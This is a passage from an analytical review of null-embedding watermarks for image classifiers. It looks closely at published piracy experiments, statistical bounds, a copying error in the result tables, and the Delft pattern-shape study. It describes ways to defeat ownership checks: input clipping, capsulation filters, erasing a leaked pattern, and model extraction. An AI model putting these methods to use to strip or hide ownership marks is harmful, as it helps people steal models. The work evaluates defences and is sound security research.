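| Activity | 87.7% → 35.5% | 87.2% → 12.2% | 5.6% → 25.2% |

Bob usually ends up with a model that no longer works and a watermark that no judge would accept. Alice's watermark rarely survives. A run passes only if it scores above 80%, so with an average of 12.2% on the activity task, her mark passed in at most about 15% of those runs. This upper bound is lower for every other task.

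*Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2021) proposes a watermark based on images that the owner transforms block by block, with the stated aim of preventing a piracy attack from removing the original mark. With null embedding, a piracy attack usually does remove Alice's mark, but she is protected because the attack also makes the stolen model worthless.

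Li and colleagues also ran the attack for 100 epochs but give those results only as a chart. They conclude that nobody can add or replace a null embedding without breaking normal classification.

### Why accuracy collapsed in 2020 but not in 2019

The 2019 attacks hardly changed the models, even after 100 epochs. In 2020, ten epochs with a new pattern cut the digit model's normal accuracy to 21.2% on average. Bob usually ends up without a usable pirated model in both cases, but the reasons must differ. His marked images clearly changed the weights in 2020, so the log(0) argument can't explain the 2020 result.

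Li and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked models on ordinary data for 50 epochs, updating every layer at the original learning rate. This harmed neither normal accuracy nor the owner's watermark, so the damage in the piracy experiment comes from Bob's marked samples, not from further training itself.

Before the attack, Alice's models did badly on samples carrying Bob's pattern, with average null scores of 10.2% on digits, 10.1% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on speech. The digit score varied by only 0.9 points between patterns. With ten classes, a model that gives every input the same label scores about 10%. Alice's training had taught her model to ignore one particular block of extreme pixels, but almost any other block still overrode the rest of the image.

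At the start of the attack, then, the model misclassifies about nine in ten of Bob's null samples. These errors produce large corrections to the weights, and pixel values of 2000 multiply them. The learning rates listed for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 are also 20 times the rate for digits, so the first weight updates from Bob's samples are likely to be far too large.

### Some of the attacks must have succeeded

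Accuracy on traffic signs averaged 11.2% after the attacks, but some runs must have scored very high. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs differ, was 28.0 points, and because accuracy can't fall below zero, low scores alone couldn't produce that spread. If one run in ten had kept an accuracy of 96% and the others had fallen to 1.8%, the average would be 11.2% and the standard deviation 28.3 points, close to the reported figures.

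The same reasoning gives a minimum number of successful attacks. On speech, the pirate watermark's average score was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 38.9 points. Let X be the score in one run, from 0 to 100, and q the share of runs in which X exceeds the verification threshold of 80.

1. The average of X² equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation: 27.8² + 38.9² = 2,286.
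2. If a run fails, X is at most 80, so X² is at most 80X.
3. If a run passes, X² exceeds 80X by X(X − 80), which is at most 100 × 20 = 2,000.
4. Averaged over all runs, this gives 2,286 ≤ 80 × 27.8 + 2,000q, or 2,286 ≤ 2,224 + 2,000q.
5. So q is at least 62/2,000, or 3.1%.

So at least about 15 of the 500 attacks on speech models passed the judge's test. Each passing run adds more than 80 to the total, so the pass rate q must be less than 27.8/80, or 35%.

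The table applies both calculations to all six tasks. The limits are calculated from the published averages and are not Li and colleagues' own figures. They assume that the standard deviations describe the 500 individual runs.

| Task | Pirate watermark, mean ± standard deviation | Runs that passed, at least | Runs that passed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11.9 ± 27.6 | 0% | 15% |
| Faces | 5.2 ± 17.9 | 0% | 7% |
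| Traffic signs | 7.0 ± 24.0 | 3% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.5 ± 25.5 | 0% | 17% |
| Speech | 27.8 ± 38.9 | 3% | 35% |
| Activity | 25.2 ± 33.8 | 0% | 32% |

A minimum of 0% means that the reported averages are possible without any attack passing, though some attacks may have passed. The minimum of 3% for speech is probably much too low. It would require 3% of runs to score 100%, another 31% to score exactly 80%, and the rest to score zero. A more natural distribution, with a quarter of the runs at 95% and the rest at 5%, has a mean of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 39.0. These almost match the reported figures, so Bob may have succeeded in about a quarter of his attempts on speech.

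### What Bob has after a successful attack

A passing watermark score also means the model still works. The watermark score is the lower of the null and true scores, and the null score can't exceed normal accuracy. So if Bob's watermark scores above 80%, the model must classify more than 80% of ordinary inputs correctly.

That could still be a serious loss for a speech model that started at 97.9%. The calculation also works for a slightly higher threshold on traffic signs, where at least about 2% of the runs scored above 85%. Alice's watermark must also have passed in at least about 4% of the traffic-sign runs. Bob's watermark may have passed in some of the same runs, which would leave the judge with two valid claims on a working model.

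Models that stayed accurate after the attack had usually learned Bob's null embedding. On speech, normal accuracy after the attack averaged 34.5%, and Bob's null score averaged 34.1%. Because the null score can't exceed normal accuracy in any run, the two differed by 20 points or more in at most about 2% of runs. The averages were also within two points of each other on digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and activity, but on faces they were 19.0% and 5.2%. So on every task except faces, Bob's main difficulty was evidently keeping the model accurate.

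Even a low success rate could be enough, because Bob can try again. He keeps a clean copy of Alice's model, and for each attempt he signs a new string, trains for ten epochs and runs the judge's test himself. If 3% of attempts succeed, he has a better than even chance within 23 attempts. This assumes all the models are equally vulnerable. If the successful attacks were instead concentrated on one or two of the ten models, his chances would depend on how Alice's training turned out.

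Retrying also has to take less computation than the alternatives. At a 3% success rate, Bob would need 33 attempts on average against a traffic-sign model, which means processing about 1.7 million training images. That is about a third of what the owner would process in the maximum of 120 epochs on 39,000 images. But Li and colleagues found that a sample of 12.8% of the training set, or about 5,000 images, was enough to train a traffic-sign model from scratch to 95.0% accuracy. Even 120 epochs on such a sample would process only 600,000 images, so Bob would do better to train his own model unless he specifically wants to claim Alice's.

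### A copying error in the published scores

The detailed results of the piracy experiment contain a mistake in the true scores of the pirate, Bob. His reported averages after the attack are identical to Alice's to the last decimal place in all six tasks, but their standard deviations differ.

Identical averages would be very unlikely, and in most cases they are mathematically impossible. For scores between 0 and 100 with mean m, the standard deviation can't exceed √(m(100 − m)), which it reaches when every score is either 0 or 100.

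| Task | Average printed for both | Largest possible standard deviation | Printed for owner | Printed for pirate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16.0 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 42.5 |
| Faces | 59.1 | 49.2 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Traffic signs | 16.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.1 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Speech | 23.9 | 42.6 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Activity | 33.5 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 |

The pirate's standard deviation is impossibly large for the printed average on digits, CIFAR-10, speech and activity. The owner's figures are all possible. The speech results contain another contradiction, because Bob's overall score averages 27.8% while his true score averages 23.9%. The overall score is the lower of the true score and one other score in each run, so its average can't be higher than the true score's average.

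The likeliest explanation is that somebody copied the owner's averages into the pirate's column and left the correct standard deviations in place. The PDF and the web version of the paper have the same numbers, so the mistake didn't arise in converting one to the other. (The headings for null and true scores are also the wrong way round. The owner's scores under "true" follow normal accuracy, as null scores should, and those under "null" are 100% before the attack.)

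If the standard deviations are right, Bob's true score must have averaged between 34% and 66% on speech and between 44% and 56% on activity, so his fixed label took hold much more often than the printed averages suggest. This doesn't affect the minimum numbers of successful attacks, which are calculated only from the overall watermark scores.

Alice's standard deviations are nearly as large as they can be, so in almost every run the damaged model gave her label either to nearly all the images with her inverted pattern or to almost none. On faces, her true score still averaged 59.1%. With 1,283 labels, a ruined model that gave every image the same random label would rarely give hers, so her true embedding must have survived in more than half of those runs. Even so, her null score fell to 3.0%, and she would have failed the judge's test.

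### Longer and slower attacks

These experiments mostly measure what an attacker can do with very little training. Bob trained for ten epochs on 5,000 images, while Li and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 epochs on all 50,000 images for the owner's CIFAR-10 models. Bob therefore processed about a thousandth of the owner's maximum. Training for 100 epochs would raise his share to 1%, or to about 11% on traffic signs, where the owner's training was shorter.

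For digits, Li and colleagues also considered a much stronger attacker who has all the training data. His attack took about ten times as much computation as training a digit model from scratch. By the usual standard the attack fails, because he could use the same data to train his own model, with his own watermark, using about a tenth of the computation.

The digit experiment doesn't cover an attacker without that data, who might accept a high computing bill because he can't train a comparable model himself. It also tests only the image task that needs the least computing, and the factor of ten could be larger or smaller for a model trained on millions of images.

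When Li and colleagues tried very low learning rates on digits, the model avoided most of the collapse but did not learn the pirate watermark. A learning rate 1,000 times lower needs roughly 1,000 times as many steps to move the weights the same distance, as long as the gradients stay similar. Without that much more training, a model that is learning the watermark slowly can't be distinguished from one that isn't learning it at all.

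### Two patterns can share a model

Alice's pattern and Bob's are compatible, since an owner can train several patterns into one model from the start. Bob's difficulty is getting from the weights Alice's training reached to weights that suit both patterns.

This fits Li and colleagues' picture of a loss landscape in which the route to such a setting goes through models that classify badly. The tenfold effort on digits also fits, since it implies that her finished model is a worse starting point than random weights. But the picture doesn't establish whether every route goes through such models or only the one that ordinary training takes.

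Ordinary training could do lasting damage. As an illustration, with numbers that aren't from the experiments, suppose a unit gives one of the block's pixels a weight of 0.1 and outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. With an error signal of 1, a pixel value of 2000 and a learning rate of 0.02, a single step changes this weight by 40, to −39.9. An ordinary pixel of 0.5 then adds about −20 to the unit's total, which is probably enough to keep it switched off. Units pass no error back while they are off, so training on ordinary images can't repair it. If this happens to many units, the model loses what it learned about ordinary images and much of its ability to relearn it.

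Alice trains on the same extreme values and faces the same risk, but her model has no accuracy to lose at the beginning, and she can start again with new random weights if a run goes wrong. Bob needs to preserve what the stolen model has already learned.

An attacker might do better by changing only a few of the weights. Yang, Lao and Li (2021), in *Robust Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks via Bi-level Optimization*, add backdoor watermarks to finished models this way. They calculate how strongly each weight affects the loss on the marked images and on ordinary ones, then change only the top 2.5% of weights, ranked by how strongly they affect the first loss and how little they affect the second. With 5 to 20 marked images, accuracy fell by at most 0.15%, even on Inception-V3, a large model for the ImageNet photo collection. All the marked images got the intended label, except in the ImageNet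 test with 20 images, where 97.5% did.

Adding a backdoor with 20 images is much easier than adding a null embedding, because the backdoor requires only 20 particular answers, while a null embedding has to preserve the correct answer for any image on which Bob puts his block. There may be too few weights that respond to the block without affecting anything else, especially as the first layers use the same filters across the whole image. Still, Yang, Lao and Li designed their method to avoid the side effect that defeats most null-embedding pirates, so it would be a stronger test than fine-tuning with the owner's original settings.

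### The test on an unmarked model

Li and colleagues attribute the resistance to the owner's watermark, which they say constrains the model so that nobody can add another. They don't report running the same attack on a trained model without a watermark, which would test this explanation. They do say, however, that an owner can't add null embedding to a finished model and has to retrain it from scratch.

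That statement casts doubt on the explanation that Alice's watermark prevents Bob from adding his. If no finished model can take a null embedding, Bob would fail on an unmarked model too. The table shows what each explanation predicts when Bob tries to add his watermark.

| Starting model | If Alice's watermark causes the resistance | If extreme pixels ruin any trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | learns Bob's watermark | learns Bob's watermark |
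| Trained, no watermark | learns Bob's watermark and stays accurate | loses its accuracy |
| Trained, with Alice's watermark | loses its accuracy | loses its accuracy |

The published experiments cover models with random weights, which is how every owner starts, and models with Alice's watermark. Both explanations imply the same results in these cases. Both could also be partly right. For example, an unmarked model might survive half of the attacks, and the difference between its survival rate and a marked model's would then measure how much Alice's watermark contributes.

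If all trained models resist null embedding, a valid mark could still be useful as evidence that its owner trained the model from scratch, since nobody could have added the mark later. But this protection would last only until someone found a good way to add null embeddings to trained models. Honest owners have a reason to look for one, because it would save them from retraining, and Bob could use it too.

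If an unmarked model accepts the watermark easily, Alice's mark does protect her. But Bob could then add his mark to the models of owners who never used null embedding and present the only null embedding in them. The judge would need to know that a valid null embedding doesn't prove who trained the model.

The unmarked digit models in Altınay's bachelor's thesis scored 95% on the null check without any null training, while Li and colleagues' marked digit models scored 10.2% with patterns they had not been trained on. If these figures are comparable, an unmarked model already meets most of the null condition, and Bob would mainly have to add the true embedding, which is close to an ordinary backdoor. That would support the view that Alice's watermark causes the resistance. But the figures come from separate programs, and a difference in how those programs handle extreme pixels could also produce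 the gap.

The comparison should therefore use one program for all three starting models. That program could build on *piracy resistant watermarks*, a separate TensorFlow version of the scheme that comes with a worked example but no attack results. The test should also report how many runs pass the threshold and the accuracy of each, because successful attacks don't show in average scores.

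## Copied models, clipped inputs and leaked keys

Instead of training a second pattern into Alice's weights, which is difficult, Bob can use her model to label a collection of images, then train a new model on them that carries his own watermark from the start. He can also run her model unchanged and block the queries that would reveal her watermark. If he learns her pattern, he can probably erase the watermark with a little training.

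### Copying a model through its answers

Lee and colleagues used the first of these attacks, called model extraction, to strip backdoor marks from stolen models. Against a null-embedded model, Bob would also mix marked images for his own null and true embeddings into the new network's training data. Alice's pattern appears in none of these images, so the new model doesn't learn it, and only Bob's mark verifies on the copy. He gains no claim to her original, which doesn't contain his mark, but her watermark can no longer show that his model came from hers.

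Li and colleagues tested the copying on traffic signs, without watermarking the copies. The original model, trained on about 39,000 images, classified 96.1% of signs correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

| Bob's images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| YouTube faces | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Randomly generated | 7.6% | 8.0% |

General photos were enough to copy a sign classifier to within about two percentage points of its accuracy. Using more photos helped little, since another extraction method reached 94.1% accuracy with 500,000 ImageNet photos.

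In a separate test, Bob had 5,000 of the original training images. He used a 2017 method that computes extra query images to correct the copy where it is least reliable. The copy reached about 95%, but the attack took about 9.5 times as long as training the original from labelled data. Computing the query images took most of that time. Li and colleagues conclude that extraction offers an attacker little benefit.

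However, their other results suggest ways to do it with less work. If Bob trains on 100,000 ready-made photos for as many epochs as Alice, he processes about 2.6 times as many images as she did, plus one quick pass to label them. If he has 5,000 traffic-sign images, he may not need the extra queries, since a sample of about that size was enough to train a model from scratch to 95.0% accuracy. Labelling the sample with the original model's outputs raised this only to 95.4%. Li and colleagues had searched for the smallest sample that worked well, so a random one might do slightly worse. Even so, the factor of 9.5 applies to only one way of making queries, and Bob can choose another.

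### What newer attacks do to the estimate

Recent attacks rely on large public image models and image generators. Raj and Varma (2025, *Examining the Threat Landscape*) took a large public model and trained only its last layer on the victim model's outputs. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025, *Attackers Can Do Better*) fine-tuned a smaller public model. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*) used a generator to make 200,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a church". They trained a copy on these images, then refined it with the victim model's outputs for some of them. In all the results below, the attacker saw only the label the victim model assigned to each image.

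| Attack | Task | Images sent to the victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and Varma | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 ImageNet photos | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Raj and Varma | 67 kinds of indoor scene | 5,000 ImageNet photos | 87.4% | 59.0% |
| Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 original training images | 93.6% | 90.2% |
| Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 related photos | 93.6% | 89.7% |
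| Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 generated images | 93.6% | 78.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 generated images | 93.9% | 81.5% |

Queries are a main constraint in these papers because the attacker has to go through someone else's server. Bob holds the weights, so he can query the model almost without limit and read the full probabilities. With probabilities instead of labels, Shi and colleagues raised their CIFAR-10 copy from 81.5% to 88.8%. Bob's main constraints are images and training time.

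Shi and colleagues report that the refining step took ten minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent first generating 200,000 images and training on them. Their copy scored 80.6% before it was trained on any of the victim model's outputs, so nearly all its accuracy came from the generator.

For traffic signs, the closest recent comparison is *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026), which measured how often a copy gives the same label as the original on the same German sign collection. Across four attacks, agreement was 75–86% after 10,000 queries and 96–97% after 100,000. The paper gives no training times and its reference list contains garbled entries, so these numbers should carry less weight than the others.

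No newer estimate has replaced the multiple of 9.5. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with each other. Still, the newer results make it hard to treat 9.5 as typical, let alone as a minimum. An attacker who has suitable images, or a public model already trained on similar ones, can probably copy a small classifier for less than it cost to train.

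Models for specialised tasks are harder to copy. The indoor-scene copy lost 28 points. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copies of a medical-image classifier were only 37–40% accurate when the queries used different kinds of image. Copying even a CIFAR-10 model takes millions of queries if the attacker has no outside images and no ready-made generator. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports one such attack in which the copy had 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real test images can't tell which of those is the better time to stop. Alice's best protection against copying is therefore data that nobody else can get, and her watermark doesn't add to that protection.

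### Cheap copies and Bob's own null embedding

The easiest attacks in the table start from a finished public model. Li and colleagues say that nobody can add null embedding to a finished model. If they are right, Bob can't add it to his copy of a public model. He would have a model without Alice's mark, which is enough if he only wants to sell it, but he would need another kind of watermark to claim it as his own.

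To include a null embedding, an attacker has to start from random weights, which usually takes more data than starting from a pretrained network. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber trained a small network from scratch on the victim model's outputs. It reached 72.3% with 5,000 original CIFAR-10 images and 90.5% with 45,000. A pretrained network of a different design reached 89.1% and 95.3%. The design accounts for some of the gap, but pretraining probably accounts for much of it, especially with 5,000 images.

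Li and colleagues trained the traffic-sign copies in their tests from scratch, so Bob could have added his pattern to those. As a countermeasure, they suggest entangling the watermark with ordinary data during training, so that anyone who copies the model's normal behaviour also copies the watermark. They were still investigating whether this would work for null embedding.

### A filter in front of the model

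Hiding a stolen model from a remote check can take one line of code, which is less effort than copying a model. The check for a null embedding sends pixel values of +2000 and −2000 to a model whose ordinary inputs run from 0 to 1. A standard image file can't hold such values because it typically stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the service scales to the range from 0 to 1. A service that accepts only image files therefore defeats the check, even if its operator doesn't know about watermarks.

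A service that accepts raw numbers can clip them, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. In the earlier example of a unit with weights of −0.1 and 0.1, the inverted pattern produced a total of 400. After clipping, the two pixels are 0 and 1 and the total is 0.1, which an ordinary image could produce. The model may well classify the image as usual, in which case Alice's null score would stay high but her true score would fall sharply. The judge uses the lower of the two scores.

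Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack*, study a more general version of this trick. A watermarking procedure has to be public if third parties are to check claims, so Bob can use it to produce as many marked images as he likes. He trains a small classifier to tell these images from normal queries and places it in front of the stolen model. When the classifier flags a query, the service returns a wrong label. The model doesn't change, so customers notice nothing unless the classifier flags normal queries by mistake.

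They score a scheme's resistance as 2 × (1 − AUC), where AUC is the probability that the best available filter rates a random marked image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Resistance is 1 if the filter can only guess (an AUC of 0.5) and 0 if it is perfect. They tested several kinds of trigger, including the out-of-range pixels of the 2019 wonder filter, on three image collections. Bob can detect those pixels without training anything, by checking whether any value lies outside the normal range. This check separates marked images from ordinary ones perfectly, so the resistance is 0. It also works against the 2020 design, which uses the same extreme values.

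Li, Wang and Zhu propose using ordinary images as triggers instead:

1. Alice picks some of her own training images and hashes each one to get a code.
2. She computes a label for each image from her key and the codes, in a chain, so that she can't choose the labels freely.
3. She trains the model to give those labels, and records her key and a combined hash of the images on a public ledger.

The triggers have no distinguishing feature for a filter to detect, because they come from the same source as normal queries. Accuracy dropped only slightly. With 100 triggers, the CIFAR-10 model scored 92.5%, about the same as with the other schemes.

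But this mark is a list of exceptions for the model to memorise, like the abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues. It doesn't make normal accuracy depend on Alice's key, so Bob could probably train the model to memorise his own list too. Null embedding uses extreme values to constrain the whole model, but they also make its test images easy to spot.

### What access a verifier needs

To get past a filter, the judge has to feed numbers straight into the model's first layer. This requires the model file, or a copy running on a machine that the judge controls. The judge has to inspect the program around the weights, though not interpret the weights themselves, because Bob could build the clipping into the file as an extra layer. The judge should also run the same ordinary images through the supplied model and the live service and compare the answers, because Bob could hand over a different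 model.

Null embedding therefore loses remote testing, the main advantage of a behavioural mark, when the operator is uncooperative. Alice then needs roughly the same access as an owner who wrote a message into the weights, and some other reason for a court to order it. A blocked query is weak evidence, because honest services also reject malformed inputs. Fan and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by adding trigger pictures to a passport model so that the owner could first check it remotely. Alice could try the same with ordinary-image triggers, after testing whether the two marks interfere with each other.

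### What a leaked pattern allows

If the service does accept extreme values, the remote check exposes the pattern to Bob. His server's logs will contain a batch of images with the same 36 pixels at +2000 or −2000. Li, Wang and Zhu mention this kind of eavesdropping as a way to get triggers for a filter. A public hearing or a careless judge could also leak the pattern.

Li and colleagues accept that Bob can then erase the mark with a little training. He writes the inverted pattern onto images, gives them their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model. He only needs to break one of the two embeddings, and the true embedding is probably easier to break because it works like an ordinary backdoor. The model still works, but Alice's claim to it fails. Erasing her mark doesn't give Bob one of his own, although knowing the pattern also helps him search for a counterfeit key.

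Li and colleagues propose training several independent patterns into the model at the start and disclosing only one. If Bob erases it, Alice reveals another.

This protects her for a limited number of disputes, because she has to fix the number of patterns before training. All her customers hold the same patterns, so one leak exposes every licensed copy. She should also register every signature before releasing the model, or Bob can say that she searched for any she registered later. It is also unclear whether the training that erases one pattern would weaken the others, since the same filters process all of them. Erasing a disclosed pattern and then measuring the hidden ones would test this directly.

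### Searching for the hidden pattern

Reserve patterns are useful only if Bob can't find them in the weights. Li and colleagues tried three published tools for detecting or removing backdoors. The best known, Neural Cleanse, looks for a small change to the input that makes the model give every image the same label. A value above 2 on its anomaly index suggests a backdoor. The average values for watermarked models ranged from 0.9 to 1.8 across the six tasks, no higher than for many unmarked models.

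The tool searched the wrong range of values, because it is designed to find small changes and the watermark uses enormous ones. Li and colleagues therefore widened its search to values between −2000 and +2000. This version flagged 6 of 60 watermarked models and 11 of 60 unmarked ones, and it identified the wrong label in all six watermarked models. A second tool, ABS, which stimulates individual units and checks for abnormal outputs, found nothing in ten watermarked CIFAR-10 models.

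The widened search is better evidence than the untested Theorem 3 of the 2019 paper, but it is still general-purpose. Bob knows from the public procedure that the pattern is a 6×6 block in which every pixel has one of two values. A search restricted to such blocks would cover far fewer possibilities and be a harder test.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

An attacker who can't find the mark can still try to damage it by fine-tuning or pruning the model. Fifty epochs of fine-tuning on ordinary data left the mark intact. Li and colleagues also pruned the models, deleting the units with the smallest weights first. The null score fell along with normal accuracy, which it can't exceed, and they found no level of pruning that removed the mark from a model still worth using.

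The third backdoor tool, fine-pruning, combines pruning and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the units in the last convolutional layer and then fine-tuned for ten epochs. Normal accuracy and the watermark both dropped after the pruning and recovered during the fine-tuning, so an attacker who restores the model's accuracy this way also restores Alice's watermark.

### Transfer learning

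Many customers buy a model to adapt it to a related task, which is called transfer learning. They replace the last layer, which holds the list of labels, and train on their own data. Li and colleagues adapted the German traffic-sign model to 17 kinds of US sign. Retraining more layers gave better results. With all layers retrained, the watermarked model reached 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for an unmarked one. When they trained only the added layer, the watermarked model reached 75.7%, compared with 79.1% for the unmarked one.

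Adapting the model can remove Alice's fixed label, because a German sign may not be on the new list. The judge then can't run the true check directly and has to restore the label first:

1. The judge replaces the last layer with a new one that has the original 43 labels and random weights.
2. The judge fine-tunes the model for three epochs on the original German training images, without any marked ones.
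3. The judge runs the usual test.

After this repair, the average watermark accuracy ranged from 92.9% to 95.7%, depending on how many layers the customer had retrained, and was lowest when the customer had retrained all of them. The true score was 100% throughout. The repair uses no marked images, so it can't teach the model Alice's pattern, and the earlier layers must have kept it. But the judge needs the customer's weights and Alice's training data, so the judge can't run this check remotely either.

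## The Delft study: other pattern shapes and a false-positive problem

In Li and colleagues' experiments, null embedding lowered normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two percentage points. In a paper presented at the SECRYPT security conference in 2025, Altınay and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tried to reduce this loss by changing the shape of the pattern. A circle did slightly better than the original square. They also dropped the true embedding, and without it, digit-recognition models with no watermark score 95% on the remaining check. They did not try adding a pirate watermark, so they only assume that the new shapes resist piracy.

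### Five ways to place 36 pixels

Li and colleagues had suggested that irregular shapes might reduce the loss of accuracy, but left this to future work. Altınay and colleagues reasoned that a square block can hide a whole feature of the object in the image. They compared it with four other patterns of about the same size:

| Pattern | Pixels it overwrites | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Square | a 6×6 block | none (the original design) |
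| Random | 36 pixels scattered over the image | hides no complete feature |
| Peripheral | the topmost and leftmost pixels | objects seldom reach the edges |
| Circular | a disc with the same area as the square | has the shortest boundary |
| Triangular | one pixel in the first row, two in the second, up to eight | less likely to cover a feature |

The triangle has exactly 36 pixels. A disc of radius √(36/π), or about 3.4 pixels, covers 37 if its centre is on a pixel.

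The Delft researchers used networks with the same numbers of layers as those of Li and colleagues, and trained five models for each pattern and five without a watermark. For each marked model, they chose 10% of the training images at random, wrote the pattern onto copies and added these to the training set, which grew to 55,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 66,000 for MNIST. Training lasted 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST.

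The table gives the average and standard deviation of each score over the five runs. The null score is the model's accuracy on images with the pattern.

| Pattern | CIFAR-10, normal accuracy | CIFAR-10, null score | MNIST, normal accuracy | MNIST, null score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 82.91 ± 0.19% | 12.14 ± 1.26% | 99.42 ± 0.03% | 95.15 ± 4.37% |
| Square | 82.44 ± 0.39% | 96.67 ± 1.78% | 99.43 ± 0.03% | 99.60 ± 0.52% |
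| Random | 82.61 ± 0.20% | 66.48 ± 5.30% | 99.44 ± 0.03% | 99.17 ± 0.67% |
| Peripheral | 82.60 ± 0.30% | 99.50 ± 0.18% | 99.41 ± 0.04% | 99.98 ± 0.02% |
| Circular | 83.01 ± 0.27% | 95.50 ± 1.17% | 99.38 ± 0.03% | 99.62 ± 0.32% |
| Triangular | 82.79 ± 0.17% | 99.44 ± 0.25% | 99.43 ± 0.03% | 99.99 ± 0.01% |

### How much the shape matters

On CIFAR-10, the accuracies of the circular and triangular models are within the spread of the unmarked ones. The circular model's lead of 0.10 points is ten images out of 10,000, and there is no reason to think a watermark improves a model.

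The square scored 0.47 points below the unmarked models and 0.57 below the circle. Both gaps are larger than the spread between runs, but five runs are too few to be sure the differences are real. If the circle and the square were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 3% of the time, according to a standard statistical test (Welch's t-test). With four new shapes in the comparison, the chance that at least one would differ from the square this much is up to 12%. The MNIST results don't clarify whether the square is worse, because all six averages are within 0.06 points of each other.

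The square also reduced accuracy much less here than in the original experiments, perhaps partly because the Delft study left out the true embedding. The Delft models were also less accurate to begin with. Altınay and colleagues attribute this to their hardware and say that 100 epochs brought average accuracy to only about 84%, while Li and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 epochs. On a fully trained model, a better shape might therefore preserve more than half a point of accuracy, or it might make no difference.

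The scattered pixels failed for a different reason. They had little effect on normal accuracy, but their null score of 66.48% on CIFAR-10 is below even the original 80% threshold. Altınay and colleagues compare the pattern to noise. It may be so disruptive because scattered pixels affect more of a small filter's outputs. A 6×6 block affects a 3×3 filter in 64 positions, while 36 scattered pixels affect it in about 280 of roughly 1,000, so more than a quarter of the model's first-layer outputs have extreme values.

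The printed procedure also places the square badly, because it uses the same hash of the signature for the row and the column. This confines the square to the diagonal when the image is square. If the program does this too, the square starts in the middle half of both ranges about half the time, compared with a quarter if the row and column were chosen independently. It would then cover the object more often than necessary. The circle's position comes from a similar calculation, though, so this wouldn't explain why the circle did better.

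### Null scores higher than normal accuracy

The CIFAR-10 null scores are surprisingly high. The triangular models labelled 99.44% of the marked images correctly, but only 82.79% of ordinary test images. Overwriting 36 pixels could hardly have raised accuracy that much.

The most likely explanation is that Altınay and colleagues measured the null score on training images, which the models had largely memorised. Accuracy on the training data was above 98% for every pattern. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the null score on CIFAR-10 was 84.1%, just below the normal accuracy of 85.6%, as one would expect for images outside the training set.

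This affects the verification threshold. Altınay and colleagues recommend 90% for CIFAR-10, which easily separates their marked models from the unmarked ones. But a judge who chose new images would probably find null scores of 83% or less, so every genuine owner would fail. To use the 90% threshold, the judge would have to test the model on Alice's own training images. The score would then partly measure whether the model had memorised those images, and the judge would lose the protection of an independently chosen test set.

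### A digit model that passes without a watermark

Altınay and colleagues dropped the true embedding because it makes the method more complicated and could reduce accuracy. They also found the null check reliable enough alone, with almost no false positives. The CIFAR-10 results support this finding, because unmarked models scored only 12.14%, close to guessing.

The MNIST results don't support it. The average unmarked digit model scored 95.15%, so under the original threshold of 80%, a judge would accept a watermark in a model that has none.

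A model can pass the null check without null training if it doesn't rely on the pixels the pattern covers. In MNIST the digits are centred and the edges are mostly blank, so a block near the edge covers no pixels the model uses. If the later layers also give little weight to signals from that area, the extreme values don't change the model's answer. Li and colleagues had added the true embedding to catch such cases.

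The model would fail the true check, because it would still label a 7 as a 7 when the judge inverts the pattern.

Without that check, the only remedy left is a higher threshold. Altınay and colleagues recommend 99% for MNIST, because the marked models score above that on average and the unmarked ones below. But they report only the average and spread of five unmarked models' scores, which isn't enough to tell how many would pass. Those figures fit scores of 99.3%, 99.1%, 96.0%, 92.0% and 89.4%, two of which would pass, but they also fit four scores of 97.1% and one of 87.3%, none of which would. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 random patterns for each task before reporting that their combined check had no false positives.

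The higher threshold also makes a genuine owner more likely to fail. The square-marked digit models averaged 99.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. If their scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight would fall below 99%. The peripheral and triangular models averaged further above the threshold, at 99.98% and 99.99%.

But those two shapes may be the most prone to false positives. The peripheral pattern always covers the edges, which matter least to a model's classifications. The printed procedure also starts the triangle in the top left corner, though this may be only an abbreviation, since the procedure omits the square's position too. Altınay and colleagues give one null score per task for the unmarked models, without breaking it down by shape. A high score from a marked model is weak evidence until someone has tested unmarked models with the same shape.

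### An extreme value of 2000 or of 8

The strength of a null embedding depends on how extreme the pixel values are when they reach the model. Li and colleagues scaled ordinary pixels to between 0 and 1 and used 2000 and −2000 as the extreme values. Altınay and colleagues also give the extreme value as 2000, but compare it with an ordinary range of 0 to 255.

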